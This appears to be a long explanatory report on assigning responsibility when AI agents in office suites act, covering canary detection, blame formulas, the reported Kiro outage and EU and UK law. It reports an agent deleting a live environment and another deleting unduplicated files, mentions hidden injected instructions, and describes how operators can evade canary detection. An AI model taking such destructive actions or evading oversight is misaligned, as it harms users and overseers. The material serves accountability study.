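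An operator who wants to avoid detection can strip out codes or rephrase everything the agent reads, so Chocron and colleagues also tested canaries based on meaning or style, such as a caller's mood or the layout of a page. Each of these is common on its own, so the authority secretly picks a combination. In the results below, it planted five, and a session counted as a match if the search found at least three of them in the conversation setting, or at least four in the other two settings.

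| Setting | Marked sessions found | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched | Found after general rephrasing | Found after targeted rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 96.4% | 1.5% | 83.1% | 19.2% |
| Web pages | 96.9% | 10.6% | 96.2% | 93.9% |
| Hacking exercises | 96.4% | 3.6% | 92.9% | 71.4% |

Targeted rewriting requires the operator to know the full list of possible canaries, but not which ones the authority picked. It works well in conversations but damages the material. In a separate test with nine canaries, it removed 28 per cent of the names and 27 per cent of the numbers from messages.

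False matches limit what the method can prove. If 10,000 conversations were in progress during the window, a false-match rate of 1.5 per cent would wrongly flag about 150 of them. Requiring six canaries out of nine would cut that to about 20, but the search would then find only 79 per cent of marked conversations. A match is therefore a reason to examine an account but is not enough to accuse its owner. The web and hacking results may also be too favourable, because the marked examples were longer than the unmarked ones and gave the detector more data to analyse.

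The method works only if the model company keeps its customers' inputs, links them to accounts, searches them honestly and does not warn the operator. The researchers assumed all this and tested the method on synthetic conversations, stored web pages and isolated exercises, not on a company's live logs. The method fails for customers whose inputs the company does not keep, and for operators who run a model on their own machines.

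Planting a canary also requires the agent to come back, so it doesn't help after a single incident. But Chocron and colleagues allow any long, unique passage the agent has read to serve as a code. If the supplier answered one of the messages last week, the text of that answer might be enough, provided the company still has its logs.

Even a correct match identifies only an account with the model company. For an agent in an office suite, that account may belong to the software vendor, which would then have to search its own records for the tenant and the user. The outsider is then asking the same question Tomas has been answering, which is whose settings let the agent act.

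### Rehearsing on past activations

Before it has an incident, a firm can find out how often its investigations would end in "undecided." Tomas picks past agent actions at random and asks Amina, who wasn't involved in them, to explain each one from the saved evidence. She succeeds if she can give the time, each layer's value and origin, and the rule that combined the layers, and if her recalculated result matches what happened. If she has to guess any of these, the case counts as a failure.

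He should draw the cases from the action log rather than the activation records, because otherwise he would miss any action that left no activation record. Some cases should be several months old, because a sample from last week wouldn't reveal problems caused by expired logs.

Suppose Amina explains all 60 cases in a random sample. If `p` is the share of all actions that she could not explain, the chance of seeing no failures is:

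```
chance of no failures = (1 - p)^60

if p = 0.05:   0.95^60 = 0.046
```

If 5 per cent of the firm's actions were impossible to explain, a sample of 60 would therefore come out clean less than one time in twenty. Setting the chance to exactly 0.05 and solving for `p` gives the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence:

`p = 1 - 0.05^(1/60) = 0.049`

A clean sample of 60 thus puts the failure rate below about 5 per cent. The limit rises quickly if some cases fail.

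| Failures in 60 cases | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% |
| 1 | 7.7% |
| 2 | 10.1% |

Five per cent may still be too many, because a firm with 2.5 million requests a year would then have 125,000 that nobody could explain. To bring the limit down to 1 per cent, Amina would need 299 cases without a failure.

A general sample is also likely to miss rare actions. If one request in 500 deletes a file, a random sample of 60 requests has an 89 per cent chance of including no deletions. Tomas should take a separate sample of the actions that could do the most harm, such as deleting files or sending mail outside the firm.

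For every failure, Amina should write down which piece of evidence was missing. If most of the unexplained cases lack a record of the vendor's default, for example, keeping the administrator log for longer won't help.

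## Dividing responsibility among vendor, administrator and user

Even if Amina can explain every activation in her sample, the people involved may still disagree about who is responsible. In February 2026, Amazon and the Financial Times disagreed about who was responsible for an outage, though their accounts of what happened mostly matched.

### The Kiro dispute

Kiro is an AI coding agent that Amazon sells to other companies and that its own engineers use. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a newspaper report based on four people familiar with the matter. According to the report, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud division, let Kiro change a customer-facing system in mid-December 2025. The agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

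Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It traced the problem to a misconfigured role (a named set of permissions) and argued that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or manual change.

| Point | Financial Times | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Service | A tool for exploring AWS costs | Cost Explorer, in one region |
| Length | 13 hours | "Brief" |
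| Kiro's part | Engineers let it make changes, and it chose to delete the environment | AI tools were involved by "coincidence" |
| Permissions | Kiro had the same permissions as its operator | The engineer had "broader permissions than expected" |
| Second approval | Nobody else had to approve the changes | Amazon made peer review mandatory afterwards |
| Cause | Errors involving an AI tool | User error |

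The two sides disagree mainly about what to call the cause. Both accounts include an outage of the same service, an AI tool in use and an engineer with broad access. Amazon's remedy suggests that one engineer could previously change a live system alone.

An activation record could settle some of this by showing which permissions the role carried, who had assigned them, whether Kiro asked for approval before deleting anything, and whether someone had changed the default approval setting. Amazon told the newspaper that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, and one page of the Kiro documentation supports this for commands. But Kiro's *Autopilot* page, updated in August 2026, describes a default mode in which the agent edits files and runs commands without asking at each step, subject to separate permission rules. Neither page proves what the default was in December 2025.

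The record was not enough to determine whether an engineer with the same access would have deleted the environment by hand, whether anyone should have expected Kiro to do it, or whether Amazon should have required a second approval from the start.

The labels "user error" and "AI error" blame the engineer or the tool, and leave out whoever gave the role its permissions and whoever decided that one person could use it without review. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) describes two ways this happens. In the first, which the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a human operator with little control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure, which protects the system. In the second, the AI model takes the blame, which protects the people and institutions behind it.

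Amazon was the vendor, the administrator and the user's employer, so its explanation kept responsibility inside the company. In Ruth's case, a vendor giving the same explanation would shift responsibility to a customer.

### Five meanings of "responsible"

People who argue about responsibility often mean different things by it:

- Causal contribution is the difference that a party's choice made to what the agent did.
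- Control is the party's power to prevent the action.
- Knowledge covers what the party knew and what it should have known.
- Role duty is what the party's job, contract or position required it to do.
- Blame is a judgement that draws on the other four.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) similarly recommends basing responsibility on each actor's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm.

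An activation record is most useful for assessing causal contribution and control. It can also link to a dated notice, which is some evidence of knowledge. Tomas has to look elsewhere for role duties, for instance in job descriptions and the vendor contract.

### Counting the changes that would have stopped the agent

Under the but-for test, a choice is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. Tomas applied this test to the deleted delivery notes by replacing one value at a time, and all four values met the test for being a cause.

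The but-for test fails when either of two choices would have been enough on its own. Leila has Copilot licences from two organisations, Web and Payments, and GitHub gives her the cloud agent if either has enabled it (the "any on wins" rule). If both have enabled it and Web had not, she would still have the agent through Payments, and vice versa. According to the test, then, neither organisation caused her to have it.

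Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, solve this by counting how far a choice was from being decisive:

`degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)`

Here `k` is the fewest other changes needed before this choice becomes decisive. Suppose an election with 11 voters is decided six to five. Any one of the six winning voters could have changed the result, so `k` is 0 and each of them scores 1. If the winner gets all 11 votes, five other voters would have to switch before any one voter's choice became decisive, so `k` is 5 and each voter scores 1/6. A choice that is not a cause scores 0.

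| Situation | k | Score for each party |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor, administrator and user must all allow the agent, and all do | 0 | 1 |
| Either of two organisations can enable the agent, and both do | 1 | 1/2 |
| Any of ten organisations can enable the agent, and all do | 9 | 1/10 |

The scores of the three parties in the first row total 3 because each party could have stopped the agent alone, so the scores can't be read as shares of responsibility. Each score also applies to a choice rather than a person. Tomas set two of the four decisive values in Owen's case, but adding their scores together would make him look worse only because the firm had two controls instead of one.

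Legal scholar Richard Wright's NESS test offers another way to handle cases like Leila's. The test, which Halpern (2014) compares with his own approach in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, defines a cause as a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions. Web's permission and Leila's request are together enough for the agent to act, but her request alone is not, so Web is a cause. The same reasoning applies to Payments.

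The score can also depend on how much the investigator knows about the software. In another of Chockler and Halpern's examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first. If the investigator considers only the two throws and the broken bottle, each throw scores 1/2. If the investigator also considers whose rock hit the bottle, Billy's throw scores 0.

Settings can work the same way. Suppose the vendor's default for file actions is on, and the firm's policy also turns them on. Under ordered override, the software uses the firm's value and ignores the default. If the activation record shows that the firm's policy decided the setting, the vendor's default scores 0. An investigator who considered only the two values would give the default 1/2, because it would have been decisive if the firm had left its policy unset. The firm's policy scores 1 either way, since changing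 it to "off" would have stopped the agent.

Chockler and Halpern measure blame separately, by averaging a party's degree of responsibility over every situation it thought possible before acting. Suppose that in a firing squad of ten, only one rifle has a live bullet and nobody knows which. The person who fires it has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

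For Tomas's blank setting on file actions, if everything else stays the same, the calculation is:

`blame = (chance that the default is on × 1) + (chance that it is off × 0)`

If Tomas thought there was a one-in-five chance that the default was on, his degree of blame is 0.2. If he should have read the vendor's notice, VN-2207, which would have made him certain, his degree of blame is 1. Chockler and Halpern allow both calculations and compare the second to judging a doctor by what he would have known had he read the medical literature. The formula doesn't determine which state of knowledge to use, and the parties usually disagree about that.

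Some evidence suggests that the measure matches ordinary judgement. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reviews experiments in which groups played a counting game and other people judged how responsible each member was for the result. Chockler and Halpern's model predicted these judgements better than a simple but-for model did. It is therefore a reasonable description of how people judge responsibility, though those judgements may not be fair. The measure leaves out intentions and the alternatives a person had, and Chockler and Halpern accept that moral questions seem to require both.

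### A scheme with shares that sum to one

A manager or insurer may want shares of responsibility, which the degree of responsibility doesn't provide. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, propose a way to calculate them:

```
contribution(p) = Pr(harm) - Pr(harm without p's decisions)
share(p)        = proportional to contribution(p),
                  or 0 if p could not have foreseen the harm

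all shares + institutional remainder = 1
```

The investigator finds a party's contribution by imagining the same events without that party's decisions, holding other conditions fixed "where meaningful". Foreseeability depends on what a reasonably informed actor in the same role should have expected, so a vendor can't avoid responsibility by failing to test its product. The institutional remainder is the responsibility that the individual parties don't account for. It falls on bodies that could have closed this gap through measures such as standards, monitoring or compensation but didn't.

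When the vendor, administrator and user must all allow the agent, the harm is certain if all three do and impossible if any one does not. Each party's contribution is therefore 1 - 0 = 1. If all three could have foreseen the harm, their shares of responsibility are equal. If only the user could not have foreseen it, her share is zero and the vendor and administrator have equal shares.

The size of those shares is less clear, because Hu and colleagues define the remainder only as what is left over. Their definitions allow shares of one third each with no remainder, but also shares of one quarter each with a remainder of one quarter. Somebody has to decide how much responsibility belongs to institutions before the shares can be calculated.

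The scheme works less well for Leila's two organisations, Web and Payments. Without Web's decision, she would still have the agent through Payments, so the harm would be just as likely and Web's contribution is 1 - 1 = 0. Payments' contribution is also 0, for the same reason. The table adds Leila's own request and leaves out GitHub's part.

| Party | But-for cause? | Degree of responsibility | Contribution under Hu and colleagues' scheme |
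|---|---|---|---|
| Web | No | 1/2 | 0 |
| Payments | No | 1/2 | 0 |
| Leila | Yes | 1 | 1 |

If Leila could have foreseen the harm, only she has a share of the responsibility. If she could not, all of it goes into the institutional remainder. In both cases, the two organisations that gave her the agent have no share, only because each did the same thing as the other. A company could exploit this by having a second department approve whatever the first had approved.

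Hu and colleagues include a rule against evasion, but it applies only to contributions above zero. In this case, the remainder can be attributed to the enterprise that owns both organisations, since it could have turned the agent off for everyone. But the remainder would still not show that two departments had enabled the agent.

The words "where meaningful" might allow an investigator to remove both organisations' decisions together, which would give them a joint contribution of 1. Hu and colleagues don't explain when to do this. Another repair is to use the degree of responsibility as the contribution. Web, Payments and Leila then have contributions of 1/2, 1/2 and 1, which become 25, 25 and 50 per cent if all three could foresee the harm and there is no remainder. The apparent precision of these percentages comes from choices about the method, not from further facts about the incident.

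Hu and colleagues trained monitors to recognise, from an agent's early steps, that a task was likely to fail. The monitors did much better than chance, but the experiments don't test the shares of responsibility. In a worked example, a monitor flags an ill-suited search query, and Hu and colleagues attribute this to the developer of a skill (an add-on for the agent) who failed to set limits on searching. That attribution is their own judgement, and the monitor doesn't calculate it.

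They also let each field set weights for different kinds of responsibility, such as legal and professional. They expect people to contest the weights, and argue that writing them down at least makes the disagreement visible. This is a good reason to record who chose the weights, but doing so doesn't correct a contribution of zero.

### When each party sees only its own part

Contributions are also hard to assess when no party knows what the others did. Helen Nissenbaum argued in 1996 that computer systems raise the problem of "many hands", because so many people help build them that it can be impossible to hold any one person responsible. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, argue that cloud software has made this harder. A product now often depends on services from several companies, each of which keeps control of its own part and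 can change it. A company may know little about others even one or two steps away in the chain. Cobbe, Veale and Singh call this limit the "accountability horizon".

*Position is Power* (2025) gives an example in which several organisations can add standing instructions to an AI model before a user types anything, but each can see only its own.

Knowledge was similarly divided in Ruth's case. The vendor knew that file actions had reached the firm but not that the site manager had saved links to the drawings. Tomas could see the firm's policies but not the state of the rollout. Ruth knew who used the folder but not why the assistant could reorganise it. None of them knew everything needed to predict the broken links.

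That is a weak defence, because each could still have acted on what they knew. The vendor could have warned Tomas that the assistant would soon be able to move shared files, and Tomas could have warned the staff. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* suggests that companies probably keep such knowledge to themselves to protect commercial confidentiality. If so, they are choosing to withhold it and should answer for that choice.

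Responsibility is harder to assign when agents trigger each other. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) leaves open whether it should fall on the owner, the user who triggered the agent or the organisation that deployed it. For an agent in an office suite, what each party controlled and knew can at least narrow down who is responsible.

### When failing to opt out counts as a choice

Tomas's best defense is that he never decided to let the assistant move files, because the vendor added that ability after he had given the estimators access. He manages dozens of settings, and the vendor can change any default while he is busy with something else.

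Research on individuals partly supports him. People often keep a default even when it is easy to change, such as enrolment in an employer's pension. A blank setting is therefore poor evidence that anyone agreed with the vendor. But these findings concern people deciding for themselves, whereas Tomas decides for others as part of his job. The tendency to keep defaults can explain why he did nothing, but he still has a duty to check.

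He also had the power to act, since he turned file actions off with a single change the morning after the incident. The feature had reached the firm on 17 August, 58 days before Ruth's request, and the vendor had given notice two weeks before that. Leaving the setting blank for eight weeks is harder to excuse than leaving it blank over a weekend would be.

Failing to opt out is close to a choice if the administrator could have opted out, knew or should have known about the setting, and was responsible for deciding. How close it is to a choice depends on the evidence.

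| Evidence about the blank setting | How far the administrator answers for it |
|---|---|
| A note records a decision to keep the default | As fully as for an explicit "on" |
| The administrator read the notice and left the setting blank | Almost as fully |
| The notice arrived, but nobody read it | For failing to read it, if that was the administrator's job |
| The vendor gave no notice, or gave a misleading one | Hardly at all |

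Investigators can easily overlook an omission. Halpern discusses how people's sense of what is normal affects what they call a cause. Leaving a settings page alone is normal, while clicking "approve" just before 212 files move is conspicuous. Ruth's click may therefore seem more important than Tomas's blank setting, although both score 1.

If nobody at the firm had the job of reading notices, the people who run the firm share the duty with Tomas. Amazon came close to this view after a later outage, on its retail site. According to Fortune (2026), the company said its systems had let an engineering team's mistake have a "broader impact than it should have". Amazon thus acknowledged its own failure to contain the mistake.

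Administrators can contain mistakes only if the software lets them. According to the Financial Times, AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator, so an engineer's overly broad role also gave Kiro too much access. KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* reports that AWS has now previewed separate identities for agents. Being able to give an agent less access than its user gives administrators more control, and so more responsibility if they leave the agent's access as broad as the user's.

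### What a vendor's notice changes

The vendor's best argument is that it published the default, announced the change and provided a switch. It can't inspect every customer's folders to find out who depends on which file. Many customers also want new features to work without setup.

This argument is stronger when the warning is specific. In Kiro's *Security considerations*, Amazon warns that a request to "clean up old files" might delete important configuration files. It tells customers not to bypass confirmation prompts on live systems and adds, "You are responsible for all actions performed by Kiro." An engineer who read this, turned off the prompts and ran Kiro on a live system would have a poor defence. But the page dates from June 2026, so it can't show what Amazon's engineers had read six months earlier.

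A notice informs the customer and may give the customer a duty to respond, but the vendor still chose the default. That default applies to every customer who does nothing, and the vendor can expect many of them to do nothing. The vendor can also leave a new feature off for existing customers until an administrator makes a choice. Some customers would then miss a useful feature, but if the feature is an agent that can move or delete shared files, missing it is usually less harmful than having the agent do something nobody at the firm had considered.

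The sentence about responsibility for "all actions" also goes too far if taken literally, because it would make the customer responsible for a fault that caused Kiro to ignore a prohibition, even though no setting could have prevented it. The vendor can require customers to accept such a term, but their acceptance doesn't settle whether the term affects legal liability.

To shift much responsibility, a notice should reach someone with authority before the change, describe what the agent will be able to do, and offer a way to refuse that works. Microsoft's notice to UK administrators about Claude in Copilot gave a date, and Microsoft respected an explicit choice of "No users", so a firm that read the notice and did nothing has taken on much of the responsibility for the result. A line about "improved file organisation" would shift very little, because Tomas could not have learned from it that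 the assistant could rearrange a shared folder.

### Prompts that a user cannot assess

A user may say that she asked for one thing and the agent did another. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues more generally that the user can't predict how an agent will act, because it may make errors or follow instructions that a third party has hidden in the material it reads. The developer can't predict it either, so there may be nobody to hold responsible. Hu and colleagues' scheme also protects the user, because it treats a harm as foreseeable to her only if someone gave her meaningful information about the risk beforehand.

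A person can foresee the kind of harm an agent might cause without predicting its exact actions. In an experiment reported in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), people acting as jurors had to consider whether a reasonable observer could foresee the same or a very similar harm from the kind of action in question, regardless of what each party knew.

The test gives different results for Ruth and Owen, although both accepted a prompt and both clicks score 1. Ruth read in her prompt that the assistant would move 212 files, and she knew that colleagues used the folder. She may not have known that the site manager's links would break, but she could foresee that people would struggle to find their drawings. She could also have cancelled and asked the site manager first.

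Owen agreed to let an agent delete duplicates. Nothing in the prompt suggested that it might mistake the only copy of a file for a duplicate. The agent chose the files while he was asleep, so he had no practical way to check them. He should be held responsible for agreeing to delete duplicates, but hardly at all for the deletion of the 28 delivery notes that had no duplicates.

A prompt therefore transfers responsibility to the user only for what she could judge from it and her knowledge of her own work. The transfer also requires that she had time to read the prompt and a real option to refuse. If Ruth's manager had told her to use the assistant for everything, her approval would count for less.

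The AWS engineer could probably assess a technical prompt better than Ruth. But if Amazon didn't expect the role to have such broad permissions, the engineer may not have known how much Kiro could delete. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* also reports, citing unnamed sources, that Amazon wanted 80 per cent of its developers to use AI at least once a week. A company that sets such a target shares responsibility for making the tools safe to use. One senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that the outages were "entirely foreseeable". If that is true, it counts against the people who set the rules at least as much as against the engineer.

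### How people redistribute blame

Nguyen and colleagues tested how people reassign blame when they can't put it on the AI. They gave each of 199 American adults two of four invented cases, one of which involved an AI system that deleted business data. The participants divided fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the system and the system itself. They then learned that an AI system can't legally be at fault, and divided the fault again among the other three.

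About 36 per cent of participants gave the AI some fault in at least one case. One participant assigned it 65 per cent of the fault for the deleted data and didn't blame the company separately, because the company wasn't directly involved in the deletion.

When the AI was no longer an option, its share often went to people other than the deployer. The victim's or user's share rose noticeably in 71 of the 97 judgements that had blamed the AI. Part of this is arithmetic, since the remaining shares had to grow to reach 100 per cent. After allowing for that, Nguyen and colleagues still found a shift towards the victim or user in 26 of 95 judgements. This is how one participant divided the fault for a leaked manuscript:

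| Party | With the AI as an option | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | 10% | 25% |
| Deployer | 40% | 30% |
| User | 35% | 45% |
| AI system | 15% | Not available |

The deployer's share fell even though there was more fault to distribute.

Which parties a report names can also affect people's judgements. In the experiments in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), adding a developer to the story lowered participants' ratings of the user but had little effect on their ratings of the AI. An incident report that names only Ruth and the assistant is therefore likely to make Ruth look worse than one that also names the vendor and Tomas. Participants in both studies judged short invented stories, so the effect may differ in a firm where people know each other, but listing every party takes little effort.

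Nguyen and colleagues also asked participants whether each party had an obligation to prevent the harm and the capacity to do so. Where one party ranked higher on these factors, it received at least as much fault in 84 per cent of pairs, compared with 57.6 per cent when the researchers shuffled the shares at random. But when participants gave identical answers for two parties, the parties' shares were within ten percentage points of each other in only 37.3 per cent of pairs, against 26.9 per cent at random. Obligation and capacity therefore predicted the order of the parties well but the size of their shares poorly. An investigator who ranks the parties and gives reasons can defend the result more easily than one who reports that Tomas was 40 per cent responsible.

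### Ranking the parties in the Harbour Road case

Tomas shouldn't rank the parties himself, since he is one of them. Suppose Amina does it, using the activation record and the vendor's notice.

| | Vendor | Firm, including Tomas | Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal contribution | Turned on file actions and access to shared folders by default | Gave Ruth access and left file actions unset | Made the request and approved it |
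| Control | Could have left file actions off for existing customers | Could have turned them off for everyone | Could have cancelled, or limited the assistant to her own files |
| Knowledge | Knew that the assistant could now move shared files | Had notice VN-2207, if anyone read it | Knew that 212 files would move and that colleagues used them |
| Role duty | To explain a new power before turning it on | To decide on settings with a wide reach | To take care with colleagues' files |

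The vendor, the firm and Ruth all scored 1 on causal contribution, so that score doesn't distinguish them. Amina ranks Ruth as the least responsible. Ruth could have stopped this one request, but the vendor and the firm could have prevented the same accident for everyone in the estimating department, and both had more reason to think about it in advance.

The order of the vendor and the firm depends on the notice. If the vendor explained in VN-2207 that the assistant would be able to move files in shared folders, and the firm received the notice two weeks before the feature, Amina puts the firm first. The firm knew how its teams used those folders and could have refused the feature with one setting. If the notice was vague or arrived late, she puts the vendor first, because it gave the assistant a new power that the firm had no fair chance to refuse.

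Amina then has to divide the firm's share of the responsibility between Tomas and his managers. Most of it is his if they made him the owner of the setting and gave him time to read notices, and theirs if they never assigned the job to anyone.

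## Meeting legal duties on defaults, records and evidence

Amina's ranking doesn't bind a court or a regulator. Either would start from a legal duty, check that it applied on the day of the incident, and then ask the vendor or the firm for records. None of the main laws on the subject expressly requires an activation record, but a firm or vendor without one may struggle to show that it complied.

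Ruth's firm has tenants in the UK and the United States. Suppose it also opens an office in Dublin with its own tenant, so that EU law applies directly. This is the legal position there in early December 2026.

| Law | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Articles 25 and 28 | Defaults for personal data; notice of new processors | In force since May 2018 |
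| AI Act, Article 4 | Helping staff to understand AI | In force, in a weaker form since July 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 50 | Telling people that they are dealing with AI; marking generated content | In force, and since 2 December 2026 older systems must mark content too |
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19, 25 and 26 | Logs, retention and changes of role for high-risk systems | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
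| Revised Product Liability Directive | Compensation for harm from defective products, including software | Products marketed after 9 December 2026 |

The dates in the fourth row come from the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. A compliance checklist from early 2026 may still give the old date of August 2026.

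### Why most office agents are not high-risk

The AI Act divides duties mainly between providers and deployers. Under the definitions in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, other than for personal purposes. The vendor of Ruth's assistant is a provider and her firm is a deployer. Ruth uses the assistant on the firm's behalf, so she is neither, and clicking "approve" gives her no duties under the Act.

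The duties on logs apply only to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift, or because it serves a sensitive purpose listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, credit scoring or border control. An agent that tidies folders or drafts emails normally falls into neither group. Under the July amendments, software used only for user assistance, automation or convenience is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

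For an ordinary office agent, the Act's logging duties won't apply in 2027 either. The Dublin office still has to take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI, though it no longer has to ensure they reach a sufficient level. The vendor has to make sure people know when they are dealing directly with an AI system. The July amendments did not postpone that duty, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS points out.

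Whether Annex III applies depends on the system's intended purpose, which is the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The law firm Gowling WLG warns that companies underestimate how many ordinary business uses the annex covers, especially in HR, personal insurance and financial risk scoring. Having a person check the results does not change the classification, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary of the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). These guidelines are not binding. Addleshaw Goddard notes that national regulators are expected to follow them, but only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

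### What the high-risk rules require of logs

Article 12 of the AI Act requires providers to build high-risk systems that can automatically record events throughout their lifetime. The logs must help to identify risks, support monitoring after the sale and let deployers monitor the system in use (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 12*, the European Commission's online copy of the text). The article lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. For other high-risk systems, the provider decides which events are relevant and could leave out the vendor, tenant and user settings.

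There is an argument for including configuration settings in the logs. The logs are meant partly to identify situations that may lead to a "substantial modification" of the system, and an investigator can hardly recognise a modification without knowing the earlier configuration. But a vendor could reply that its own switches are part of the original design, so changing one does not modify the system.

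Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, unless other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 26*). In an office suite, the logs sit on the vendor's servers, but the customer can search and export them and may be able to set how long they are kept. The vendor and the customer both arguably control the logs, so each may assume the other is keeping them.

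Six months is also slightly longer than the 180 days for which Microsoft keeps Copilot audit entries by default. Six calendar months last 181 to 184 days, depending on the start date. An entry from 1 March would have to be kept until 1 September, but Microsoft would delete it on 28 August under the default. A deployer that relied on this default for a high-risk system would therefore miss the six-month minimum by one to four days.

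According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, most mid-market companies have written retention policies but often can't prove that the policies cover the AI systems in question or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs. A dated export of one old log entry would be better evidence than the policy.

Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. For a cloud agent, the vendor's release history would therefore help determine whether the customer has any duties. The amended regulation does not specify whether a new default counts as a change of design. Giving an agent the power to delete files probably would count, but the case is weaker for turning on a power it already had.

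### When a customer becomes a provider

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* sets out three ways a deployer can take on the much heavier duties of a provider. The deployer can put its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modify one, or change the intended purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk.

Turning on a vendor-supplied switch will rarely have this effect. A substantial modification is one that the provider did not foresee or plan in its original assessment, and a vendor has presumably planned for its own switches.

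A new use is more likely to cause trouble. cdbf.ch, a Swiss site on banking and financial law, gives the example of a Swiss bank that uses a general-purpose chatbot to rate the credit of somebody living in the EU. Or suppose the Dublin office starts using its assistant to rank job applicants, although the vendor sells it for general office work. No setting has changed, so Tomas would find nothing by comparing snapshots, and the only evidence is in the requests. It is debatable whether one request by one employee changes a system's intended purpose, but a regular practice that managers know about very likely does.

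Once the firm becomes the provider, the vendor no longer counts as the provider of that system. The vendor must still cooperate by supplying technical documentation, describing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. Under the July amendments, breaching this duty can lead to a fine once the article applies.

However, the vendor has no such duty if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Such a clause could leave the Dublin office with a provider's duties but not the information it needs to meet them. Amina should check the vendor's terms for this clause now, and the firm should tell staff which uses it forbids, because no switch is likely to block those uses.

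### Data protection by default

The GDPR applies to information about identifiable people, whether or not an AI system is high-risk. It distinguishes between the controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, and the processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. For mail and files in an office suite, the firm is normally the controller and the vendor its processor. The UK's version of the regulation has kept similar rules, so most of this also applies to Ruth and Tomas.

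Article 25 requires the controller to ensure that, by default, it processes only the personal data necessary for each specific purpose. The duty covers how much data the controller collects, what it does with the data, how long it keeps them and who can see them. A feature can be switched on by default and still comply. An agent that summarises only the message a user has open may well do so, but one that reads every mailbox in case it finds something useful probably does not.

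The article places this duty on the controller, even when someone else chose the default. The GDPR's recitals only encourage software producers to take data protection into account. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, advises controllers that buy ready-made software to switch off functions that lack a legal basis or don't fit their purposes. It may therefore be fair to excuse Tomas's blank setting, but the setting may still put the firm in breach if the agent handles personal data unnecessarily.

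The firm could counter that Article 28 lets a processor act only on the controller's documented instructions, and that a setting nobody has changed is not a documented instruction. If the vendor decides for itself to use the data for a new purpose, it becomes a controller for that use, with a controller's duties. The vendor will answer that the contract treats the product's configuration, including its defaults, as the customer's instructions. The outcome therefore depends heavily on the contract's wording and on any evidence that the vendor explained the change beforehand.

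Activation records are personal data too, so the firm needs a purpose for keeping them and a date for deleting them. Investigating incidents is a reasonable purpose, but it doesn't justify using the records to monitor staff.

### When the vendor brings in another company

Article 28 also restricts a processor's use of other processors. Most cloud contracts give the vendor general permission to add them. In that case, the vendor must tell the customer about each intended addition or replacement so that the customer can object. The vendor must also bind the new processor to the same data protection obligations and remains fully liable to the customer for that processor's performance.

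The EDPB's guidelines say that the vendor has to draw attention to each new processor, and that access to a list that changes from time to time is not enough. The guidelines only interpret the law, and UK courts don't have to follow them, but the guidelines still give Amina a good reason to ask how a notice reached the firm.

When Microsoft made Anthropic a processor for Copilot, it had to give this kind of notice, and the "No users" option gave customers a practical way to refuse. With other services, the only way to refuse may be to cancel the subscription, which is hardly realistic for a firm that keeps all its drawings there. To show that it had a real opportunity to object, the firm should keep the notice and a record of when it arrived, what options it offered and how the firm answered.

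The duty to give notice under Article 28 applies only when a new company is involved. The vendor of Ruth's assistant added file actions in August without bringing in another company, so the duty did not apply. The change that broke the site manager's links could therefore have arrived without any notice under this rule. A new subcontractor would have required notice even if it only checked spelling.

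### Product liability after 9 December 2026

The revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they were not careless. It expressly includes software, and its recitals cover software that customers use over the internet. EU countries had to write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and the older rules continue to govern products marketed before then. The directive does not apply in the UK.

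The older rules let a manufacturer avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. Under the revised directive, a manufacturer cannot use this defence if the defect comes from a software update within its control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. A manufacturer has control as long as it can supply updates itself or through somebody else, so a cloud vendor rarely loses it. Under the recitals, an older product counts as newly marketed on the date of an update that substantially modifies it, so a vendor's 2027 release could bring an agent from 2025 under the new rules.

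Only people can claim under the directive, and only for certain losses. It covers death, personal injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It covers damaged property, unless the owner used it exclusively for work. It also covers destroyed or corrupted data, unless anybody used the data for work, even in part. Owen's employer therefore couldn't claim for the 28 delivery notes, both because it is a company and because the notes were business records. A family could claim if the same agent deleted their photographs.

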